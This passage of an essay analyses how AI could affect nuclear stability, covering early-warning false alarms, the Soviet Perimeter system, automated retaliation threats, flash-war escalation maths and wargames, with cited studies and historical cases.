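Some theorists think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters well, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to frighten anyone. Press observes that almost all nuclear states have rejected this reasoning for their own forces. China was the main exception, but it has begun to build a force more likely to survive an attack. He adds that even sceptics of AI-assisted searching, including Geist, concede that the people who operate nuclear forces will be less confident that those forces are safe.

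A worried government can build more missiles, which may start an arms race but makes its forces safer. It can also plan to launch on warning, or become willing to attack at a lower estimated risk of being attacked. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. Horowitz likewise expects that states more confident they can retaliate will be less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces.

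Better surveillance could be especially risky at the start of a crisis, when many launchers and submarines are still at their bases. Fetter and Sankaran warn that if a state sees its opponent preparing to move them, it might think this is its last chance to attack. The opponent may anticipate this and move them earlier or in secret, which would worsen the security dilemma.

There is little direct evidence of how strongly leaders would react to such fears. China's nuclear expansion is consistent with them, but China may also want more weapons because it has become richer and more ambitious. Johnson's argument that perception matters at least as much as capability is plausible here, but only if leaders believe the search technology works or soon will.

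### When conventional attacks hit nuclear systems

A country can also endanger an opponent's nuclear forces without trying to find them. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this problem entanglement. His *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) examines satellites, radars and communication links that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An enemy has good reasons to attack these systems in a conventional war, but the victim may think the attack means a nuclear strike is coming.

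American early-warning satellites, for example, detect the heat of missiles at launch, whether they carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and help regional missile defences aim. China might attack the satellites during a war over Taiwan so that its conventional missiles could get through those defences. Washington would then lose part of its ability to detect a nuclear attack, and might suspect that China had intended this.

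In a smaller case in May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a radar station near Armavir in southern Russia. The station is part of Russia's system for detecting nuclear missiles, but even two friendly governments disagreed about what it was for. A Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Russia used such radars to watch Ukrainian military activity, while an American official worried that the attacks could make Russia think its ability to deter the United States was under threat. Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons.

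AI could make such mistakes more common. Targeting software might rank a communications centre highly because many enemy units depend on it, and the file might not show that some of those units are nuclear. An officer with only a few minutes for each target may not find out. Cyber operations raise the same problem, because the victim may be unable to tell whether an intruder is gathering intelligence or preparing to block a launch order.

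As one remedy, Fetter and Sankaran suggest replacing a few large warning and communication satellites with hundreds of small ones, so that an enemy could shoot down several without disabling the system. But if nuclear messages travelled over the same commercial networks that armies use for drones and artillery, an attack on those networks would concern nuclear commanders too.

### Ukraine's raid on the bomber bases

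On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had smuggled drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins on trucks. Drivers parked the trucks near air bases, the roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew out. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 117 drones took part and that preparations had lasted more than 18 months.

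The drones struck aircraft at Olenya in the Arctic and at Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had also struck two bases closer to Moscow and hit 41 aircraft in all. American officials gave Reuters an estimate of about 20 aircraft hit, around ten of them destroyed. Satellite images showed wrecked Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers. Both types can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia no longer builds either.

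AI had a limited part in this, and most of the achievement lay in getting the trucks into position. According to the SBU, pilots controlled the drones remotely, and when some drones lost their signal, software guided them along a planned route to their targets. Ukraine also reportedly trained algorithms on retired Soviet bombers in a museum so that the drones could recognise the aircraft's weak points. Finding the bombers did not require AI, because they were standing in the open at known airfields and were visible in commercial satellite pictures.

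Russia's defence ministry called the raid a terrorist attack. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators still met in Istanbul the next day, as planned. On 4 June Donald Trump said that Vladimir Putin had told him "very strongly" that he would have to respond. Two days later Russia fired more than 400 drones and dozens of missiles at Ukraine, and the ministry described the attack as a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". Russia also moved some bombers to more distant bases. It showed no public sign of having prepared to use nuclear weapons, even though its published doctrine allows it to use them if an attack on critical military sites would disrupt nuclear retaliation.

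This is good evidence that a conventional strike on nuclear forces does not automatically lead to nuclear escalation. But several things made restraint easier for Russia. It still had its land-based missiles and submarines, so it could retaliate against any nuclear attack. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. And Russia had been using the same bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Moscow could see an obvious reason for the raid other than disarming Russia.

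If American drones had destroyed the same aircraft during a confrontation between Washington and Moscow, Russia would have had to consider whether its submarines and mobile missiles were next.

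## Less time to judge a warning of attack

In that situation, Russia's leaders would have relied on early-warning satellites and radars to find out whether American nuclear missiles were also on the way. They would have had minutes to decide whether to believe the data.

### From launch to decision

A missile fired from a silo in Russia or the United States takes about half an hour to reach the other country. Early-warning satellites can detect the launch almost at once, but radars on the ground can't see the warheads until they rise above the horizon. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a set of declassified American documents with commentary, gives the warning times the United States could expect during the Cold War:

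| How the United States would detect the attack | Time left before impact |
|---|---|
| Satellites see the launch of a land-based missile | 25–30 minutes |
| Radars see its warheads | about 15 minutes |
| Radars see a missile from a submarine near the coast | 3–7 minutes |

A president would get only part of this time to decide. Officers first have to judge whether the signal is real, reach the president and explain it. If the president orders retaliation, staff have to send the order and crews have to fire the missiles before the incoming warheads hit the silos. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, knew that this left three to seven minutes for the decision. A missile from a nearby submarine could land before those minutes were up. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) points out that neighbours such as India and Pakistan also have less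 time, because their missiles travel a shorter distance.

On his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), the analyst Pavel Podvig describes how American officers checked warnings around 1980. A suspicious signal led to a conference call between command centres. Officers held 1,500 to 2,000 of these calls a year, and fewer than 100 of the events that prompted them looked as if they might threaten North America. If a warning seemed serious, senior commanders joined a second call. The president would have joined only a final call, which officers had never needed to hold.

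### What caught the false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, had been testing its computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation had somehow reached the live display. According to the National Security Archive, the many accounts that blame a technician for loading the wrong training tape distort what happened. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

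Missile crews went on high alert, and ten fighters took off. The president's flying command post also took off, without the president aboard. Officers cancelled the alert because neither the satellites nor the radars showed any sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that people were sceptical from the start because tensions with Moscow were low, and that they took about six minutes to decide against retaliation.

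Officials told Carter in a memo, since published by the National Security Archive, that NORAD's system was designed to send such warnings automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Several centres therefore received the same message, which might have been mistaken for independent confirmation of an attack.

The next serious alarm, which Podvig has reconstructed from declassified papers, began at 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD replied that no sensor had detected anything. The display cleared, and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes into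 the alarm, the Pentagon's display began to show an attack too.

By 2.39 a.m. staff at the command centres were convinced that the data were wrong. Even so, ten minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer brought senior commanders into the call, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The call ended 32 minutes after the first false reading, by which time a real missile from a Soviet silo would probably have landed.

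The fault was in a computer chip that cost less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the lines worked. The number was normally zero, but the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. On 6 June, the error recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and Strategic Air Command again told its crews to start their engines.

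Robert Gates, later defence secretary, recounted that an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then rang back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but Podvig links them to the alarm of 3 June.

After the June alarms, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned Carter that another malfunction might cause a false alert, but assured him that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident, arguing that the same errors could have been much more dangerous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or had been in a serious confrontation with the United States.

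The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when its satellite system reported several American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a malfunction because there were so few missiles and the radars had not picked them up, according to War on the Rocks. He correctly reported a fault instead of an attack. The missing radar signal was weak evidence at first, since real missiles might still have been below the radars' horizon, so Petrov also had to rely on his general knowledge that a country starting a nuclear war would probably fire more than a handful. It is uncertain how close this came to war, because his superiors would also have had to believe the alarm.

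In all these cases people compared the warning with something that did not depend on the faulty equipment. But Podvig doubts that human involvement guarantees much. In June 1980 officers could see direct data from satellites and radars that showed no attack, but they still gave weight to a display of random numbers because their checklists required them to act on it. He asks readers to imagine that the display had instead shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there understood how the software had reached its conclusion.

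### How likely an alarm is to be true

Even a very good warning system can give mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it gives one false alarm every 1,000 days. These figures are invented. Over a million days there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is:

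99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

The example applies Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence. The actual equipment gave false alarms more often than the example assumes. NORAD told Senate investigators that its computers or communications sent out false information two or three times a year. At that rate, an alarm in the example would be real only about 1% of the time.

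The answer also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. In a crisis, leaders may think the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 100. An alarm from the same equipment would then seem 91% likely to be real. A government that would fire once the risk of attack reached 20%, like the one in the simplified version of Ellsberg's model, would wait in the first case and fire in the second.

A second sensor helps a great deal. Suppose it also detects 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms only 1% of the first system's false alarms.

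| Daily chance of attack before the alarm | Chance it is real, from the alarm alone | If the second sensor confirms it | If the second sensor sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 91% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.9% | 9% |

In the crisis case, a second look that finds nothing cuts the apparent risk from 91% to 9%. But if the second sensor is a ground radar, waiting for it uses up 10 to 15 of the 25 to 30 minutes of warning that the satellites provide. For a missile fired from a submarine near the coast, there may be no time to wait.

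The second sensor also has to be independent of the first. If one program processes the data from both, an error in it can produce both a false alarm and its apparent confirmation. An enemy that destroys early-warning satellites during a conventional war, for the reasons Acton describes, removes one of the checks when leaders are most inclined to believe a warning of attack.

### Training software on attacks that never happened

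AI could improve these odds by recognising false alarms better. If software cut them from one in 1,000 days to one in 10,000, the chance that the alarm in the first example was real would rise from 9% to about 50%, but it would still be as likely to be false as real. Officers who had hardly ever seen a false alarm might also be quicker to believe the next one, in line with the experiments on automation bias.

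The main technical difficulty is a lack of training data on real attacks. Engineers have plenty of recordings of events that were not attacks, such as space launches and missile tests, but none of a nuclear attack on a country with modern sensors. Horowitz therefore expects they would have to train the software on simulated attacks, which makes errors more likely. The software could miss a real attack that differed from the simulations, perhaps because the attacker had jammed some of the sensors.

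Software could also mistake a false alarm for a real attack. The false attack of 1979 was a simulation. Software trained on similar simulations might have classified it as real with great confidence, because the data would have matched its training data almost perfectly. A hacker who knew how the simulations worked could try to cause the same error on purpose.

The confidence figure on the screen can also mislead. Suppose engineers train the software on equal numbers of days with and without an attack. With the detection and false-alarm rates in the first example, 99.9% of its alarms during training would be correct. If it then displayed "99.9%" with an alarm on an ordinary day, the true chance of an attack would be 9%. Engineers know how to correct for this, but the correction requires the daily chance of nuclear war, which nobody knows.

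Testing would also be slow. To be 95% sure that the system gives fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 days on average, engineers would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. They could save time by replaying old recordings, but most of those come from peacetime.

### Preparing to retaliate quickly

Faster conventional war could make leaders less willing to wait for confirmation of an attack. Horowitz describes how governments may come to fear losing too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. If precise strikes destroyed a country's radars and command posts in the first hours of a war, its leaders might expect to be dead or cut off by evening, as many of Iran's leaders were on 28 February 2026. There are several ways they could make sure they can still retaliate, but all of them make a mistake more dangerous.

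Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles before an incoming attack can destroy them in their silos. Bombers can turn back if the alarm proves false, but nobody can recall a missile. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who became a leading critic of these arrangements, thought that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, once American war plans included an option to launch while under attack. Before that, he argued, the United States had insisted more on confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

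Leaders can also pre-delegate, giving commanders the authority to retaliate in advance, which protects against an attack on the leaders themselves. But a commander who has lost contact with the capital may be unable to tell whether an enemy has destroyed it or a cable has failed. Automatic retaliation doesn't require anyone to survive or make a decision, so the outcome depends on whether the designers chose the right rule.

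Horowitz also notes, however, that nuclear powers already plan for losing a conventional war, often quickly, so a faster defeat would not be an entirely new problem for them. A country with nuclear-armed submarines hidden at sea can lose its army in a day and still retaliate a week later. The danger is greater if the conventional attack also damages the systems that carry nuclear orders.

Nuclear-armed states differ in how quickly they could launch after a warning of attack. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes under launch-on-warning postures, which France does not have. China and India, which have promised not to use nuclear weapons first, typically store their warheads separately from their launchers in peacetime, so a false alarm would have to last much longer before it could cause a launch. In France, Russia and the United States,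 one leader can order a nuclear strike, while China may require the agreement of a group.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union went furthest towards automatic retaliation. In the 1980s it developed a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, because it feared that an American strike could kill its leaders and cut its communications before anyone ordered a response.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the Soviet Perimeter system worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether there was still a communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. According to *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019), three officers in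 the bunker would then launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and trigger the launch of all remaining missiles.

On these accounts, Perimeter was only partly automatic, since the officers could have refused to launch. It also required a nuclear explosion, so the false displays of 1979 and 1980 would not have triggered it. A leader who trusted such a system could ignore a doubtful warning, because retaliation would follow if the warning was true. Perimeter may therefore have reduced the pressure to launch on warning, although it would have been dangerous if a nuclear accident had coincided with a communications failure.

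Much about Perimeter is uncertain. Horowitz notes disagreements about how it functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most of the accounts he relies on, it passed authority to local commanders, a vaguer description than three officers in one bunker. Some reports suggest that it still exists. The National Security Archive thinks only Russian documents could show how it developed.

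Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American equivalent would go further by using AI. Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, attacked the idea, mainly because removing people could lead to an accidental launch.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might also automate retaliation to make its threats more believable. If Russia invaded a NATO country and threatened nuclear war against anyone who intervened, NATO might doubt that a Russian leader would risk Russia's destruction. It might take the threat more seriously if a computer would carry it out.

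Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments, first reported in the preprint *Out of the Loop Again*. British respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin himself would make the final decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected such an attack.

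The 800 participants in the first experiment were members of the public. On average, those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the other version, and the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. Among them, 20% strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of the other group. Still, between 42% and 47% supported defying him, so the automated threat was far from irresistible.

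The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, dropped the sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was again more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third surveyed 117 members of the British Parliament, who each read both versions in random order. Automation made them about nine points less likely to support defying Putin. Yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, and they did not think accidents were significantly more likely with the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or thought it would be easier to explain backing down to voters.

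The experiments offer moderate evidence that automation can make a nuclear threat more persuasive. They probably overstate the advantage, because respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing. Respondents also had no option to attack the system before it could fire. In Schelling's model, if a government raises the risk that it will launch by mistake, its opponent has a stronger reason to strike first.

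### Whether faster warning gives leaders more time

The speed of AI, which worries critics, could also give a leader more time to think. Suppose a missile fired from a submarine will land in ten minutes. If officers need four minutes to decide that the signal is real and crews need three to launch in response, the leader has three minutes to decide. Software that cut the officers' step to one minute would give the leader six. Horowitz thinks the extra time could let leaders rely less on snap judgement and more on the slow, deliberate reasoning that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2 thinking.

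The software gives the leader more time only if the leader trusts it. If officers spend the three minutes it saves checking its output by hand, the leader gains no time. Military planners could also use the saved time to launch sooner.

A better use of AI might be to compare sensor readings. People spent much of the half hour in June 1980 confused, although they could already see that no satellite or radar had detected an attack. A program that showed the mismatch between the warning and the sensor readings at the top of every screen could have shortened the alarm, and it would not have needed training on simulated attacks.

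Horowitz also expects leaders to resist giving up control of nuclear weapons. In 2016 Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, said he wanted people aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia is the main exception. In 2018 Putin described Poseidon, a nuclear-armed uncrewed underwater vehicle that SIPRI says will reportedly operate autonomously. Horowitz notes disputes over how close it is to deployment, and even over whether it exists.

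### Trust in the software and confidence in the arsenal

In his 2026 article, Horowitz suggests that the hopeful and the fearful arguments may each be right at a different time. He divides the adoption of a technology into three periods, according to how well people's trust in it matches its quality.

In the automation bias period, people expect more from the technology than it can do, so they may deploy it too early and stop checking it. An officer in Petrov's position might accept the alarm as real, or a government might take chances in a crisis because it overestimates how well its surveillance works. Horowitz considers this the most dangerous period for strategic stability.

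In the trust gap period, the technology has improved but people have become too suspicious of it, perhaps after accidents. Horowitz's historical example is the American Civil War, in which Union generals were slow to adopt repeating and breech-loading rifles that already worked. In early warning, officers might ignore software that could have identified a false alarm. He adds that a little excess suspicion may still be useful because it protects against automation bias.

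In the calibrated period, experience has brought trust into line with performance. Training can help people get there sooner.

Horowitz presents this as a conceptual model and acknowledges there is not yet enough evidence to test it. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a wave of hype. Nuclear early warning gives people unusually little experience to learn from. A doctor who uses diagnostic software finds out within weeks whether it was right about hundreds of patients, but a warning officer may spend a whole career without seeing a real attack. Militaries could therefore go on trusting AI too much or too little for a long time.

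His second claim is that states take more risks with nuclear automation when they are less confident that they can retaliate. A country with secure submarines can keep slow, human procedures, while North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to automate. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Horowitz also expects autocrats to be more willing to take the risk, because they may not trust their own officers to obey a launch order.

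Perimeter fits Horowitz's claim if confidence includes confidence in being able to give the order. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads but feared that nobody would be left to order their use. Current postures fit the claim less well. Russia and the United States have the largest arsenals, yet they are the two states SIPRI names as ready to launch on warning. China and India have traditionally been slower to launch, despite having smaller forces. Horowitz could reply that these postures date from the Cold War, and that his claim is about the effect of AI when all else is equal. But the postures suggest that doctrine and habit can matter as much as the security of the arsenal.

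Like Lieber and Press, SIPRI expects small arsenals to be more exposed than large ones. But its 2025 assessment puts more weight on AI outside the nuclear forces, especially decision-support systems that shape what leaders believe long before anyone considers a nuclear launch. Software can predict where a missile will land, because its flight follows physical laws, but it is much less reliable at inferring what an enemy intends, which is what a leader in a crisis most needs to know. The assessment relies on earlier research and cannot establish how large the added risk is.

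SIPRI suggests that requiring several people's approval at critical points could reduce the danger. This would work best if they had separate sources of information. If they all read the same software-generated summary, any error in it would reach all of them, just as the same false message reached all the command centres in 1979.

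## Automated forces that react to each other

Requiring several people's approval helps only if there is time to ask them. If two hostile fleets both let software decide when to shoot, they could fight much of a battle before their officers knew who had fired first.

In a hypothetical case, American and Chinese drone boats patrol the same stretch of sea. Each navy has given its boats a reasonable rule: if one comes under attack, the others nearby fire at the attacker. Then a sensor on one boat mistakes a breaking wave for a missile launch, and the boat fires. The other navy's boats shoot back, as programmed. The first navy's boats now detect a real attack and respond to it. Every shot after the first follows the rules correctly, so engineers would find no malfunction in those shots.

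A navy might hesitate to give its boats such a rule, but it may also fear an enemy that has done so. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicts that adversaries will counter autonomy with more autonomy, until people can no longer effectively supervise everything the AI is doing (CNAS, 2026).

### When an exchange grows

The calculation is simplest if each response is a fixed multiple, *g*, of the action before it. After *n* responses, the size of the latest one is:

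first action × *g*ⁿ

If *g* is above 1, the exchange grows. If it is below 1, the exchange fades.

Suppose the systems respond every 10 seconds, and people need five minutes to understand what is happening and intervene. That leaves time for 30 responses. If each response is 1.2 times the size of the action before it, the last is about 237 times the size of the first action. If each is 0.9 times the size, the last is only about 4% of the size of the first action.

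| *g* | After 1 minute (6 responses) | After 2 minutes (12 responses) | After 5 minutes (30 responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 17 |
| 1.2 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 237 |

Faster machines fit more responses into the same five minutes, but speed doesn't determine whether the exchange grows. With a response every five seconds, a *g* of 1.2 would make the last response about 56,000 times as large as the first action, while a *g* of 0.9 would shrink it to about 0.2% of the first action. Whether the exchange grows or shrinks depends on the rules people have written and on how accurately the sensors measure what the other side did.

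Two governments could both order a strictly proportionate response and still have a *g* of 1.2. If each side's sensors counted decoys and debris as missiles, and so overestimated every salvo by 20%, each side would fire back 20% more missiles than it had received.

The two sides can also have different values of *g*. If one fires 1.2 times what it received and the other 0.8 times, each full round multiplies the exchange by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the exchange slowly fades. One cautious side can therefore stop the growth by itself, though its commanders would have to accept firing less than they received.

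### What slows a real exchange

No force can keep multiplying its fire for long, because its ammunition is limited. If the drone boats' exchange began with one missile, *g* were 1.2 and each side had 100 missiles, both would run out in a little over three minutes. The exchange would end long before the fire had grown by a factor of 237, but the two sides would already have fired about 200 missiles.

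Distance can slow the exchange much more. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes about five and a half minutes to cover 100 km. If the software shoots back only after a missile has hit something, people have five minutes before the first response. If it shoots back as soon as it detects a launch, which would be launch on warning on a small scale, the exchange can run at one response every 10 seconds. A boat also can't return fire at something its weapons can't reach.

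Rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may shoot, can also impose a limit. A navy could let each boat fire two missiles and then require a person's approval for more. This would reduce *g* to zero after a few rounds, as long as commanders did not remove the limit in a crisis.

These physical limits hardly apply in cyberspace. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Paul Scharre for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarises his view that logistics constrain physical war, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. A 2020 article published by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation argues that defenders against automated cyber or electronic attacks have to let machines respond, because waiting for a person would cause a critical delay. Two programs could therefore exchange thousands of moves before anyone noticed. But the exchange would become a war in the ordinary sense only if it damaged something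 that mattered outside the networks, such as a power grid or a missile-warning system.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The usual evidence that automated systems can drive each other out of control comes from the stock market. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* reports that at about 2.30 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the Kansas asset manager Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of American shares. The order was large but not especially unusual.

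The firm used a program that sold in proportion to how much others were trading, without regard to price or time. Regulators later found that the sale was finished within 20 minutes, though it would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised the volume of trading, so the program sold faster.

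By 2.42 p.m. the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down more than 300 points on the day. In the next five minutes it lost over 600 more, bringing the day's fall to 998.5 points, or about 9%.

At 2.45 p.m. and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price of the futures began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and some sold for a cent. By 3.07 p.m. the market had regained most of the 600 points. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from their 2.40 p.m. value, according to IT Brew (2025).

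The cause of the crash is still disputed. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and an American regulator said the trader was "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that contributed to the crash (Scharre, 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*). Scharre concludes that the crash probably had several causes, but that automated trading at least made it worse.

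### How far the analogy goes

Scharre sees similar conditions in war. Trading firms keep their algorithms secret, as armed forces would, so nobody can test beforehand how rival systems will interact. An algorithm that reacts predictably is also easy to manipulate. A trader can place orders designed to make it sell, and an enemy could learn what makes a drone boat fire. People supervise the stock market in principle, but Scharre says that at these speeds they are like an inattentive driver in a self-driving car.

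The analogy overstates the danger in one respect, because a program can repeat a trade thousands of times a second at little cost, while a missile takes minutes to arrive and a ship carries few of them. But the market recovered within 20 minutes partly because very cheap shares attract buyers, and a government whose fleet is half destroyed has no comparable reason to stop fighting. Governments also can't undo a missile strike, whereas the exchanges could cancel trades afterwards.

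Scharre's most important distinction is that regulators can pause a market, while war has "no arbiter to call 'time out'". He is right, because no outside body could halt two fleets within five minutes, and the UN Security Council would take longer than that to assemble. He repeated the point in Foreign Policy (2018), where he warned that a flash war would be far worse than a flash crash.

Even an outside authority with the power to pause trading may not stop a crash. After the 2010 crash, American regulators introduced new pauses for individual shares. When the market fell sharply again on 24 August 2015, exchanges triggered these pauses nearly 1,300 times with minimal impact, according to a paper cited by Fortune (2016). A pause can interrupt algorithms that are reacting to each other, but it does less to stop people who want to sell anyway. Similarly, a pause would do less to stop two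 governments that had decided to fight than to interrupt automated forces that were reacting to each other.

War also has an advantage over the market because it usually has far fewer participants. Either side in a two-sided exchange can break the loop by holding its fire, whereas one trading firm among thousands can't stop a crash by switching off its software. Scharre concludes that militaries will have to build their own fail-safes. But a government would have to decide to pause while missiles were still landing on its ships, or trust software to decide for it.

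### RAND's game of thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND study led by Yuna Wong, included a wargame about this problem. It was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons.

According to the Sasakawa article, the United States opened the game with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system, but the carrier was so little modernised that the attack had little effect. American and Japanese warships then exercised around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their missile defences set to operate fully autonomously, while China only watched.

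China, directed by its AI, next used a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side could see no point in it, and the blockade failed. China then turned to submarine attacks and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine.

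Those were the first deaths in the game. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalls that she had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much, but "it was a different game after that". China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets in a full-scale attack, damaging them and killing people. The fleets withdrew out of range and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had gone on.

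RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the moves in the Sasakawa account point more strongly to misunderstanding. The Americans couldn't interpret a blockade that an AI had designed, and China seems to have treated attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk. The fully autonomous missile defences were the part of the game closest to a flash war, and they provoked no reaction during the exercises.

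Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. This could make a threat more believable, as in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments on automated nuclear retaliation, but it removes human checks when they are most needed. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between enemies, especially signals that one side wants to stop. A naval officer might recognise a deliberately small salvo as an invitation to end the fighting, but a drone boat following the rule in the first example would shoot back.

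RAND thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines were at risk, and most likely when machines made the decisions and people were at risk. In the game, the United States and Japan were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But China kept the initiative, while the United States and Japan were more cautious and were left reacting. A government that drew lessons from that result might decide to delegate more decisions to machines.

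One game cannot show how likely any of this is. Different players might have ignored the cargo ship or negotiated after the first deaths, and there was no second game under the same conditions for comparison. The weapons were also imaginary, so somebody had to decide how they would behave. Wargamers are still working on the question six years later. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know. We Should Find Out*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers with AI systems as the players.

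### When the only loss is a drone

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg designed his wargames as experiments. Groups of military officers and other national security professionals faced similar crises in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft, which was a drone for some groups and had a crew for others. The groups that lost a drone tended to respond more mildly and were less inclined to strike back than those that lost a crew. Because the scenarios differed mainly in whether anyone was aboard, the experiments give better evidence about the effect of losing a drone than a single free-flowing game can.

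A real case followed the same pattern in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone over the Gulf region. Donald Trump approved retaliatory strikes and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to shooting down an unmanned aircraft.

In the feedback model, replacing crews with drones lowers *g* as long as people decide on the response. Lin-Greenberg's players decided for themselves how to respond, and his drones were remotely piloted aircraft. A weapon programmed to return fire wouldn't respond more gently because nobody had died, unless its designers had programmed it to. His results therefore support replacing crews with machines, but provide little evidence about replacing commanders with them.

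Drones may also cause more incidents, because governments take risks with them that they wouldn't take with a pilot, and opponents are readier to shoot at them. Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft leads to a serious clash one time in 10, and the loss of a drone one time in 50. If drones have ten times as many incidents, they will still cause twice as many serious clashes. This happened in RAND's game, when China shot down uncrewed aircraft and soon afterwards lost a submarine with its crew.

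### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the closest real test so far, because both countries have nuclear weapons and used drones in large numbers. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir with missiles and bombs, and Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian fighter jets. India later admitted losing aircraft but did not say how many.

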